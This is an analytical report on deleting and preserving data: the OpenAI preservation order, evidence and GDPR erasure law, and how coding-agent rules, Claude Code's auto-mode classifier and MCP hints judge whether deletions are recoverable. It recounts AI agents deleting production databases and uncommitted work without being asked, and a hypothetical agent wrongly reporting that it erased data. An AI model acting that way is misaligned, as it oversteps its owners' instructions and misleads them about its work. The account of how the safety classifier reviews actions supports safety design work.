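In its objection to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already had tens of billions of chats, far more than anyone could read, and that both sides expected to analyze a sample. It also argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone was deleting chats to hide infringement. From the publishers' own figures, it inferred that at least 99.994% of the chats they wanted preserved were unrelated to their claims. It added that API customers can't choose particular logs to delete, so they couldn't have hidden infringement that way.

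The two sides were in effect arguing about whether other chats could replace the deleted ones. If users' reasons for deleting chats have nothing to do with copied articles, the remaining chats probably contain about the same share of them, and a sample of those chats is just as useful for estimating it. If users are more likely to delete chats that contain copied articles, the remaining chats can't make up for the missing ones, however many there are. Wang invited proposals for testing whether the deleted chats differed in any material way. Content that nobody can restore may still be replaceable for one purpose, such as estimating a percentage, but not for another, such as proving what ChatGPT told a particular user.

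Wang wrote of data that OpenAI "has been destroying", while OpenAI (2025), in a letter of 14 May, described it as data that its users had chosen not to retain or that it had agreed with customers not to retain. OpenAI warned in the letter that the order would prevent someone from deleting a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering work.

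Two users asked to join the case, according to Slashdot, which relayed a report by Ars Technica. Both objected that OpenAI was keeping data that users had told it to delete. Wang turned down the first, who was acting for his company, because the company needed a lawyer to file the request. The second, Aidan Hunt, said he sometimes sent ChatGPT highly sensitive information, and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected his request too.

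At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

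OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court entered on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are.

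OpenAI said in late October that the data it still held ran from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still within the 30-day delay before destruction when Wang issued her order. The publishers later made a separate demand for 20 million chats, which OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

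### When lost evidence can be replaced

The agreement did not change the parties' duties under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost. A court can act under the rule only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and the information "cannot be restored or replaced through additional discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties.

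Suppose a manager deletes an email that her company had a duty to keep. If the company restores it from a backup, or the recipient produces a copy, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply, even if she was careless. If no copy turns up and the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to remedy the harm. The most severe measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the email was damaging or deciding the whole case against the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

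This is a loss rule in nearly the sense used here. It counts copies held by anyone who can be made to produce them, not only the party's own backups. Under the official notes to the rule, efforts to restore information should be proportionate to its importance in the case. The rule probably wouldn't have applied to the SaaStr or PocketOS deletions, even if the databases had been evidence in a lawsuit, because Lemkin and Railway got the data back.

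But Rule 37(e) covers the consequences of losing evidence and doesn't permit anyone to delete things that can be restored. The duty to preserve evidence comes first, and courts have other powers against a party that disobeys a specific order. If OpenAI had ignored Wang's order and then found the deleted chats in a backup, it would have had a good defense under Rule 37(e), but it would still have disobeyed the judge. Lemkin made a similar complaint about his agent, that it had disobeyed his instructions.

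### What European regulators accept for backups

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Under Article 17, a person can require an organization to erase data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the organization may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent it relied on. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims and legal duties under EU or national law. An organization normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more if necessary.

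The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* on 10 February 2026. The report draws on investigations by 32 authorities and answers from 764 organizations. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for erasure requests that affected backups, and many excluded backups by default without giving a reason.

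The EDPB doesn't require organizations to edit every backup immediately. Backups protect people's data against ransomware and other incidents, and changing one may damage its integrity. If an organization has good reason to leave a backup alone, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply them again to any system it restores.

Suppose a customer makes a valid erasure request on 3 March and the company erases her data from its live database two days later. It keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, so the last backup that contains her data expires in early April. If the database fails on 20 March and the company has to restore the 4 March backup, her data comes back. The company must then check its list of requests and erase her data again. It has to store that list somewhere the restore won't overwrite, because if the list is in the same database, the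 restore will remove the record of her request.

An agent restoring a backup in an emergency can easily miss this step. If PocketOS had erased anyone's data on request in the three months before its database was deleted, the old backup that Crane restored would have brought that data back. People working through a weekend emergency might well not think to check for it.

Regulators haven't set a limit on how long personal data may stay in backups after someone exercises the right to erasure. In February 2026 the EDPB said only that it might consider guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. Some organizations told the authorities that they waited for new backups to overwrite old ones, or updated or deleted backups at set intervals, such as every month. One authority found it hard to conclude that organizations deleting data in stages over long periods were erasing it without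 undue delay. A company that replaces its backups every month is therefore probably in a better position than one that keeps them for years.

An organization can remove one person's data from a backup without deleting the whole backup. Some replace the personal data with strings of random characters, which the EDPB lists as a best practice. The EDPB also recommends that organizations follow established standards for secure erasure and verify that the erasure worked. `rm` can leave a file's contents on the disk, which may help an owner who removed the file by mistake but is a problem for a company that has to prove it erased the data.

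### Why a soft delete may not be erasure

The EDPB reports that some organizations let people delete an account, profile or app but kept the account and possibly other personal data in their internal systems. These organizations seemed to think that this satisfied an erasure request, a confusion that the EDPB says undermines the right to erasure. It also found organizations that only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. However, the GDPR no longer treats data as personal once it is truly anonymized, meaning that nobody can link it to a person.

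In a footnote, the EDPB cites *Nowak*, a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice took erasing copies of examination scripts to mean that they are "destroyed". This single remark about exam papers doesn't settle how every database must work, but it fits the rest of the law. The GDPR counts storing personal data as processing, so a company that hides a customer's record but keeps it is still processing her data.

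A soft delete can still be a lawful first step when it leads to destruction on a set date. The EDPB describes one such tool as "interesting". At the end of the retention period, the tool gathers a person's data from all of an organization's systems, moves it to a separate, anonymized system that employees can't reach, and permanently erases it a month later. This resembles a trash folder with a fixed recovery window and no restore button for staff.

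An organization may also have to keep data while it determines whether an erasure request is valid, and the EDPB suggests restricting use of the data in the meantime. An agent that handles such requests could set the data aside and ask a person, which is safer than erasing it immediately or refusing. If nobody then decides, the company may miss its deadline.

### A ban on destruction and a duty to erase

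A soft delete can comply with a ban on destroying records and still violate a duty to erase them, because a copy survives. Under the ban, a surviving copy helps the person who deleted something. The broker-dealer complies because it can re-create the order, and the manager avoids Rule 37(e) because the recipient has her email. But if an organization has a duty to erase, a surviving copy is evidence that it hasn't finished.

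Preservation and erasure also differ in whose access matters. When a broker-dealer preserves an order, the firm must be able to retrieve it, but the clerk who deleted it need not be. When a company erases a customer's record, hiding it from her and the support staff isn't enough, because the company still has her data if an administrator can restore it later.

Suppose a shop in Dublin keeps customer files in an Amazon bucket with versioning on. A former customer asks the shop to erase her file, and the shop's lawyer confirms that the request is valid and no exception applies. The shop's agent, which is instructed to "always keep a copy", sends a plain delete. This only adds a delete marker and leaves the earlier version in the bucket, but the agent reports that it has erased her data. The agent has followed its instruction and put the shop in breach of the GDPR.

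The safeguards that protect data from an agent can have the same effect. If the shop has denied the agent permission to delete versions, somebody else has to complete the erasure. If the file is under a compliance-mode lock, the erasure may have to wait until the lock ends. A cautious agent might also save an extra copy in its own folder before deleting anything. That is sensible before a risky cleanup, but after an erasure request it leaves the shop with personal data where nobody will look for it.

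Keeping everything can be unlawful even if nobody has asked for erasure, because the GDPR limits how long organizations may keep personal data. The EDPB describes a Finnish case in which the authority fined a private parking enforcement company €75,000, later reduced to €70,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed. The Maltese authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quote, because no law required the insurer to keep it.

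An organization can also be banned from deleting data that another law requires it to delete. Wang's order explicitly covered chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. OpenAI didn't clearly say whether the order violated the GDPR. It said that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't match its privacy standards. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal duties, but it covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but it is much less clear how far it would cover millions of chats unrelated to the lawsuit. The October 2025 agreement later released European data from the order without giving a reason.

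An agent shouldn't have to resolve a conflict like that, but it can easily make it worse. An agent that treats every user's request as final may destroy evidence that a court has ordered the company to keep, while one that treats every deletion as dangerous may keep data that the company has no right to hold. An agent that is unsure has a good reason to wait, because the company can still erase data later but may be unable to restore a record it destroyed too early. Waiting does leave the person who asked at risk, because erasing the company's copy won't recover data that someone has stolen in the meantime.

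## How current agent rules are worded, and whether recoverability can be judged

An agent that is supposed to wait when it is unsure needs a way to tell which actions are risky. Companies that make coding agents have written rules for this, many of which concern Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. A developer saves a version by "committing" it. Git can bring back committed work, but it usually has no copy of uncommitted changes.

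### "Destructive/irreversible"

The PocketOS agent quoted a rule from its instructions in Cursor that forbade "destructive/irreversible" git commands the user hadn't requested. This is only the agent's account of Cursor's rule, but *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reproduces the same phrase from Anthropic's instructions for its coding agent: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands unless explicitly requested".

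The slash leaves it unclear whether a command has to be both destructive and irreversible or only one of them. Suppose a developer has committed everything, and an agent runs `git reset --hard` to take the project back three commits. Those commits disappear from the branch, and the files change to match. But Git normally keeps the removed commits for some weeks, and a developer who knows where to look can restore them. The command is then destructive in the ordinary sense but not irreversible. OpenClaw's template uses "destructive or irreversible", which covers the reset whether or not the developer can undo it.

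The rule also covers only Git. Tom's Hardware reports that the PocketOS agent admitted it "ran a destructive action without being asked", but that action was a request to Railway, not a git command.

Some git commands with harmless names destroy work. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user describes an agent that ran `git restore` on a bibliography file. The command replaced the file with Git's stored version, discarding several new entries that the user had never committed. The user couldn't recover them from Git's or Cursor's history. A list of forbidden verbs could have prevented this only if it included "restore".

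In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, another Cursor user remembers typing something like "Do not run destructive commands" into a text box in the settings. The user writes that the box had since gone, leaving only lists of allowed and forbidden commands, which the user thought too narrow to bother with. After the agent ran the reset, the user remembered that each file had a timeline of earlier versions. Whether the reset could be undone therefore depended partly on a feature outside Git that even the user had forgotten at first.

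*Leaked Prompts*, a page on the website of the code editor Zed, contains an instruction that covers both commands. It forbids an agent to "overwrite, remove, or revert changes you did not make" unless the user explicitly asks. To follow it, an agent only has to know whose changes they are, not whether Git, the editor or a backup has a copy. The instruction therefore protects the owner's right to decide as much as the content, since it forbids reverting a colleague's edit even when anyone could restore it in seconds.

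### What Claude Code's auto mode blocks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this mode by default since August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier's targets as actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". The detailed list in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* is much more varied. The clauses that bear on deletion include these:

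| What the classifier blocks by default | What the clause names |
|---|---|
| "Force push" | A command |
| `terraform destroy` and three similar commands | Commands |
| `git reset --hard`, `git restore .` and several similar commands | Commands, with a presumed loss |
| "Mass deletion on cloud storage" | A verb, a quantity and a target |
| Deleting files from a shared temporary folder by wildcard or age | A verb, a target and a way of choosing the files |
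| Deleting a resource that holds data, if Claude didn't create it in the session and the user didn't name it | A verb and a target |
| "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session" | A loss and a target |

The last clause comes closest to a loss rule, since it would apply to an overwrite as well as to `rm`. But it doesn't specify who must be unable to restore the file, or for how long. It also protects only files that existed before the session, so it doesn't cover notes that a user saves while the agent is working, although the clause about resources that Claude didn't create may cover them.

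The cloud storage clause uses the number of deletions as a proxy for harm but sets no threshold, so the classifier has to decide how many count as "mass". The clause apparently applies when an agent puts delete markers on 10,000 objects in an Amazon bucket with versioning on, although this destroys nothing. It doesn't apply when the agent permanently deletes the only version of one set of accounts, so another clause has to cover that deletion.

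By default, Anthropic's classifier treats git commands such as `git reset --hard` as discarding uncommitted changes. Before running these commands or `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result, which shows whether the project contains uncommitted work. If it doesn't, a reset has none to discard. This check is an attempt to judge a command by what it would destroy in a particular folder at that moment, which a list of verbs can't do.

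The classifier usually has less information. It sees the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but Claude Code removes the results of those commands so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier. Suppose an agent lists the company's backups, finds one from this morning and then asks to delete a file. Unless somebody has set up a way to pass on the list, the classifier has to judge whether the deletion is irreversible without knowing that the backup exists.

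Claude Code treats edits differently from deletions. It approves most file edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, although an edit can replace the entire text of a file that was never committed. Anthropic presumably wants to avoid reviewing every small change to a program, but the distinction is based on the type of operation rather than on what could be lost.

Claude Code has an extra check for `rm` on "critical paths", which include the top of the file system, its top-level folders, the user's home directory and the working folder. Users can normally pre-approve commands in the settings or through a script, but not these deletions. Most modes ask the user or refuse. In auto mode the classifier decides, so a model can still approve the deletion without any person seeing it.

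This check uses location as a sign of importance. It applies to a home directory that the user backed up an hour ago, but not to a folder inside it that holds the only copy of a thesis, unless the agent is working in that folder.

Users can add rules by stating them in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code doesn't store the ban separately as a rule, so compaction can remove it. Summer Yue believed this had happened to her ban. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks a named tool or command in every mode. A deny rule can block `git push`, but a user who wants to forbid irreversible loss has to rely on a model's judgment.

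Judgments about recoverability can shift from whether something *can* be restored to whether anyone would want it back. To study auto mode, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Leaking a company's entire source code was a 10, and deleting rows from a production database was a 7. A 0 was a "fully reversible" action in the local workspace, "like overwriting a scratch file". But overwriting a scratch file is permanent if nobody has a copy, and it is harmless because the contents don't matter. An agent that confuses harmlessness with reversibility might call a deletion recoverable because it considers the file unimportant.

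### A hint with two values

Agents also use tools from other companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. A company's "server" offers tools such as `delete_file`, and the agent's software, the "client", determines whether they can run without the user's approval. The server can attach hints to each tool to help with that decision.

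In the Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool with `destructiveHint`. Under the protocol's schema, a tool marked true "may perform destructive updates to its environment", while one marked false makes "only additive updates". The default is true, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, unless the server has marked it as read-only.

By this definition, a tool that moves a message to the trash and one that erases it permanently are both destructive. A tool that corrects a phone number probably is too, since it replaces the old number. The client can't tell from the hint which of these changes the owner could reverse. The schema has no field for how long the content can be recovered, who can restore it, or what restoring it would require.

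The server's author also sets the hint once for the whole tool, but the tool's effect may depend on how the agent uses it. Amazon's delete operation, for example, can either add a marker, which could even be called additive, or destroy a version. If one tool offers both, the author has to choose a single value, and the cautious one is `true`.

Companies that use the hint explain it differently. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* defines it as "may modify or destroy data", while PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module* has "destructive/irreversible effects", with the same ambiguous slash as the git rule. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes setting the hints automatically from a label on each action, such as "read", "write" or "delete". A tool labelled "delete" presumably gets the same value whether or not the service behind it has a trash folder.

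In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers warned that an untrusted server can use the hints to describe a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use controls such as sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt.

A working group on the hints planned to consider whether the server should evaluate some of them during each call. That could help with the Amazon example, because the server could check the bucket's settings first. A second true-or-false hint for reversibility would be simpler and would separate trashing from permanent deletion. But it would not show how long recovery remains possible, and an owner about to leave for a five-week holiday would need to know that Gmail empties the trash after 30 days.

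### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more detailed label. Their preprint of 17 November sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes:

- **R0, no effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- **R1, restorable:** the earlier state is on record, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has seen the change.
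- **R2, compensable:** a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a limited and knowable cost.
- **R3, hard to recover:** recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. This class also includes changes to access and availability.
- **R4, irreversible:** nobody can recall the effect or make up for it, as when data is destroyed beyond recovery or disclosed to outsiders.

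They suggest that an agent may carry out R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it tells the user afterwards. It should ask before R2 actions unless they fall within a budget the user has approved, and it should always ask before R3 actions. It should never carry out an R4 action on its own. Their software treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4.

The class depends on whose ability to undo the deletion is considered. An agent that can only add delete markers in an Amazon bucket may be unable to remove them, so hiding a file this way might be R3 for the agent and R1 for an administrator. Deleting the PocketOS volume in April was R3 at best for Crane, since only Railway could restore the data.

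With AI help, the pair drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They also translated the protocol's own hints into the five classes and compared these with their labels for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The hint-based class differed from the label for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was more severe for 85 of them and less severe for 33.

Most of the agreement came from tools that have no effect. Of the 178 comparable tools that the draft labels place in R1 to R4, the hints gave the same class for only 83. Part of the gap comes from the translation, which can't produce R2, so all 13 comparable tools in that class were bound to differ. The translation also puts every tool in R4 unless the hints mark it as read-only or as confined to a closed system, which is why 32 of the 39 tools labelled "hard to recover" came out as irreversible.

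These figures measure disagreement between the hints and the draft labels, and the labels may be wrong. Sufi reviewed a selection of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided because he did not have enough evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

The matches were mostly at the two ends of the scale. Sufi confirmed 28 of the 34 "no effect" labels and 30 of the 34 "irreversible" ones, but only one of the 31 "restorable" ones. Of the other 30 tools labeled "restorable", he moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. If this pattern is typical, it is easier to agree that an action has no effect or cannot be undone than that it can be undone exactly.

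The review is too weak to establish the pattern, as Waghmare and Sufi say themselves. One of them was the only reviewer. For 139 of the 148 ratings, he approved an AI system's proposals in batches, and at least one proposal overlooked that a search tool could also write a file. They had planned to measure agreement between three people but didn't. They therefore don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. They attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who performs the recovery, whether outsiders saw the change and whether possible failures count. Two people reading "recoverable" in an agent's instructions could easily differ over the same things.

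### Restoring over a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or from a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Trashing a personal email that nobody else uses can meet all three conditions during the 30 days Gmail keeps it. An audit log may meet only the first, because it can show what a record contained without giving the agent a way to restore it. The third condition also covers effects outside the content. If a customer has already bought something at a wrong price, restoring the shop's full price list doesn't cancel the sale.

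Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work, even if the copy is perfect. Amazon's sample rollback code can do this. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a shared report at two o'clock and then rewrites the opening badly. At three, a colleague adds a paragraph near the end. At four, the owner notices the bad opening and restores the two o'clock copy, which brings back the old opening but removes the colleague's paragraph.

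Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. In some trials a second person's edit followed the agent's, and they then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change:

- Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit every time.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since kept the later edit, but left the agent's mistake in place for a person to deal with.
- A three-way merge, which works out who changed what by comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the mistake and kept the later edit if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it also left the file alone.

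The four files differed only in their character sets and line endings, so they are closer to one test run four times than to four tests. They show that software can lose somebody's work by restoring a file exactly, and the reason would apply to any shared file. They don't show how often this happens in real offices.

The same thing happened in a small database, where another writer added a row to a table the agent had created. Dropping the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the row. An agent that compared the database with its starting point would have found no difference and could have reported a complete recovery.

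The usual way to undo a Git commit is to move the branch back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When another contributor had committed since, it removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file remained on disk. When the agent's commit had completed a merge, moving back did not restore everything, because Git's record of the pending merge was lost.

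Closing a browser tab can destroy a draft, even though it isn't ordinarily called deletion. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore feature. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three. They ran the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. An agent told to "tidy up the open tabs" has to know what each page saves before it can tell whether closing the tab is reversible.

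All these tests used artificial data on local machines, and Waghmare and Sufi chose them to check particular claims about recovery. The two didn't test systems in real use or two people writing at once, and they don't claim that their classes reduce harm. The examples of failure are stronger evidence than the labels, because one failed restoration refutes a claim that a method always works.

### What "recoverable" leaves open

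An agent under a rule that allows "recoverable" deletions has to judge whether an undo command exists and whether it would work in that particular situation without destroying anything else. The agent often can't determine the second from the tool it is using, as the destructive hint illustrates.

An agent can sometimes make an action recoverable by saving a copy first, instead of guessing whether it already is. Waghmare and Sufi's software must confirm the copy before the action goes ahead, and in their file tests it withheld the edit when copying failed. This is safer, but it may not prevent many interruptions. They replayed 1,209 ordinary runs from existing agent tests and counted the calls for which their software would have asked permission. Allowing saved copies reduced the count only from 1,904 to 1,903, because it applied only to certain additions to files. The reduction might be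 much larger in a job that consists mostly of editing private files.

Recoverability can also change after the agent has acted. At two o'clock, the agent would have been right to call its rewrite of the shared report recoverable, because the owner could have undone it without losing anything. By four, restoring the copy would have erased what the colleague wrote at three, though neither the copy nor the recovery window had changed. The agent couldn't have prevented this by judging more carefully, because it couldn't have known what the colleague would write.

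Restoring a file therefore needs the same scrutiny as deleting one. If a rule against unrecoverable loss covers an agent's edits but not its repairs, the agent may destroy the colleague's paragraph while correcting its own mistake. Before replacing the current file, the agent should check for later changes and keep a copy. If the two sets of changes overlap, it should leave the choice to someone who knows which text matters.

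## The two wordings tried on the same operations

Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives an agent access to her personal Gmail account, her files on Amazon S3, her website's code in Git and her order database on Railway. She wants to stop it from deleting things, and she is choosing between a verb rule and a loss rule. Her verb rule could read:

> Do not delete, trash, erase, purge, wipe, destroy or empty anything, and do not remove any file, message, record, marker, volume or key. Do not run `rm` or `unlink`. This applies even if someone can undo the operation.

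Her loss rule has to be longer, because it must settle who restores the content, how soon, to what state and at what cost, and how the agent is to know:

> Do not cause the loss of any content that I haven't told you to destroy. Count content as lost unless all of these are true:
>
> - I can restore it myself, with the access I have now and without help from you or the provider.
> - I can start at any time in the 24 hours after your action and have the content back within an hour.
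> - It comes back exactly as it was just before your action, and restoring it removes nothing that anyone has added since.
> - Restoring it costs me no money and takes me at most 15 minutes of work.
> - You have confirmed all this before acting, by checking the current settings or restoring a test copy.

She chooses the numbers, and some verdicts depend on them. The last condition is strict because a backup can fail when someone needs it. Railway warns in its Postgres guide that "a backup you have never restored is unverified".

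### Returning to an earlier state

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have a formal version of what the loss rule requires. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if there is a way to undo all its effects. They call it "uniformly" reversible over a set of states if a single sequence of further actions undoes it in all of them. They write this as π[a[s]] = s, which means that from any state s in the set where the agent can take action a, taking a and then carrying out the sequence π leads back to s.

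Removing the newest delete marker undoes a plain S3 delete in any bucket with versioning on. If the agent can also delete from even one unversioned bucket, no single undo works for all of them. A list of forbidden verbs sorts operations correctly only if each operation is either reversible everywhere the agent might use it or irreversible everywhere.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into a quantity. They were working on agents that learn from rewards, and they wanted to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an agent closed off possibilities. They begin with reachability, which measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

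R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy, a way for the agent to choose its actions, and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that makes slow returns count for less. When γ is 1, R is the agent's best possible chance of ever reaching y.

Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped its last action:

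d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states, so d is the average drop in reachability. In a world with one file and three states, the file is in its folder, in the trash or destroyed. When γ is 1, trashing the file carries no penalty, because the agent can still reach all three states. Destroying it makes the folder and trash states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3.

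That calculation leaves out the date when the trash empties itself. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the same problem with a vase that an agent puts on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole at first, but it breaks some steps later without any further action by the agent. They therefore compare the two futures that would follow if the agent did nothing more. If the trash empties after 30 days and each day counts 1% less than the day before, the penalty for trashing the file becomes about 0.49, compared with 0.67 for destroying it immediately. On this measure, a soft delete with a time limit only postpones the loss unless somebody steps in.

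The definition leaves out who can restore the earlier state. The policies in the formula are the agent's own, which can mislead in both directions. An agent that can add delete markers but not remove them is penalized for hiding a file that the owner could bring back in a minute. An agent that destroys the owner's file after saving a copy in a folder only it can open gets no penalty, because it can still put the file back. A model of the world could include the owner and her administrator as things that respond to the agent, but the result would still be one number that doesn't show whose access it depends on. The loss rule includes the words "I can restore it myself" for this reason.

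Krakovna and colleagues also point out that their measure counts the time a return takes but not its other drawbacks, and that it values all states equally. They ran it only in small grid worlds, and the exact calculation becomes impractical in anything larger.

In one of their experiments, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. When the penalty compared the present state with the starting state, the relative-reachability agent took the dish off the belt to keep it from being eaten. An agent told to "make sure nothing is ever lost" has a similar reason to stop the owner from emptying her own trash, so the rule's first line forbids the agent only from *causing* losses.

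*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds the missing cost of undoing an action. It calls an action k-bounded reversible if the agent can undo every possible outcome at a cost of at most k, and it distinguishes a return that may succeed from one that is sure to. In the paper's example, a shopping agent puts an item in a cart and places the order. If the item has shipped, getting back to a full cart costs at least 12 units: 10 to return the item, one to search for it again and one to add it to the cart. But adding it can fail whenever the shop runs out, and the agent may have to repeat the search any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit.

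The chance of an easy recovery is therefore a poor reason to go ahead. A Gmail user who has emptied her trash can send Google a recovery request in minutes but has no assurance that it will work. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person when it can't find an acceptable upper limit.

### Ten operations

The table shows how both rules apply to ten operations the owner hasn't requested. The assumptions are that she wants the content, no other copy exists, and the agent knows how each system is set up. "Harmful" means she ends up unable to recover content.

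| Operation | Verb rule | Loss rule | Where a rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a received message to Gmail's trash | Forbids | Allows | Verb rule forbids the harmless, if she looks within 30 days |
| Emptying Gmail's trash | Forbids | Forbids | Neither |
| Deleting an S3 delete marker | Forbids | Allows | Verb rule forbids the harmless |
| Saving over a file in an unversioned S3 bucket | Allows | Forbids | Verb rule permits the harmful |
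| Saving over a file in a versioned S3 bucket | Allows | Allows | Neither |
| Cutting the time S3 keeps old versions from 90 days to 7 | Allows | Forbids | Verb rule permits the harmful |
| Scheduling an encryption key for deletion in 30 days | Forbids | Allows | Loss rule permits the harmful, unless somebody cancels |
| `git reset --hard` with uncommitted work | Allows | Forbids | Verb rule permits the harmful |
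| Deleting a Railway volume in the dashboard | Forbids | Allows | Verb rule forbids the harmless, if she acts within 48 hours |
| Deleting a Railway volume through the API, before the change | Forbids | Forbids | Neither |

The verb rule gives the wrong result six times and the loss rule once. These aren't error rates, because the list includes many operations whose names don't match their effects. In an ordinary week, both rules might well treat most of an agent's `rm` commands correctly. The loss column also assumes that the agent never gets the facts wrong.

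The owner could repair the verb rule by adding "overwrite", "reset" and "change retention settings", but each addition would bring its own false alarms. A ban on overwriting would stop the agent from correcting a typing mistake in a versioned file, even though the owner could restore the earlier version, as AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* confirms. A ban on `git reset` is easier to defend, because the command can lose a staged version of a file even without `--hard`. Waghmare and Sufi found this when they used it to take a file out of the staging area, where Git holds changes for the next commit. If the developer had kept editing the file after staging it, staging it again picked up the newer text instead of the version staged earlier.

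A ban on deleting also stops an agent from clearing up its own mistakes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by whether an agent can undo them. It uses creating and deleting a file as an example of actions that reverse each other, but it also lists deleting "unique data without backup" as irreversible. Whether a deletion can be undone therefore depends on whether the data exists elsewhere.

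The loss rule fails to protect the encryption key because the owner can cancel the key's deletion for 30 days and the rule requires only 24 hours. If she raised the minimum to three days, the rule would also forbid deleting a Railway volume in the dashboard, but it would still let the agent schedule the key's deletion. To block that too, she would have to require more than 30 days, and then the agent couldn't move a newsletter to the trash.

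Whether a rule allows an operation can also depend on who must be able to restore the data. If she had a Workspace account, a rule that accepted restoration by "me or my administrator" might allow the agent to empty the trash.

"Harmless" isn't quite accurate for the dashboard deletion, because the owner's shop is offline until she restores the volume through the emailed link. The loss rule allows this outage because it protects only content. In the last row, the result under the loss rule changed to "allows" once an agent could confirm the new recovery window, which Railway (2026) announced on 1 May.

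### Day 40 and 1,560 orders

Under the loss rule, the agent may trash mail because the owner can move it back. Suppose that on 1 March it trashes eleven messages, including a supplier's contract, without telling her. Gmail permanently deletes them on 31 March. When she looks for the contract on 10 April, she can't restore it. The contract is lost even though the agent complied with the rule when it trashed the messages and did nothing on the day Gmail deleted them.

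A soft delete protects her only if she notices the loss and restores the data within the recovery window. Here she needed 40 days and had 30. Backups have the same limit. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent deletes a database record and nobody notices until day 40, the record survives only in a monthly backup, and only if it existed when that backup ran.

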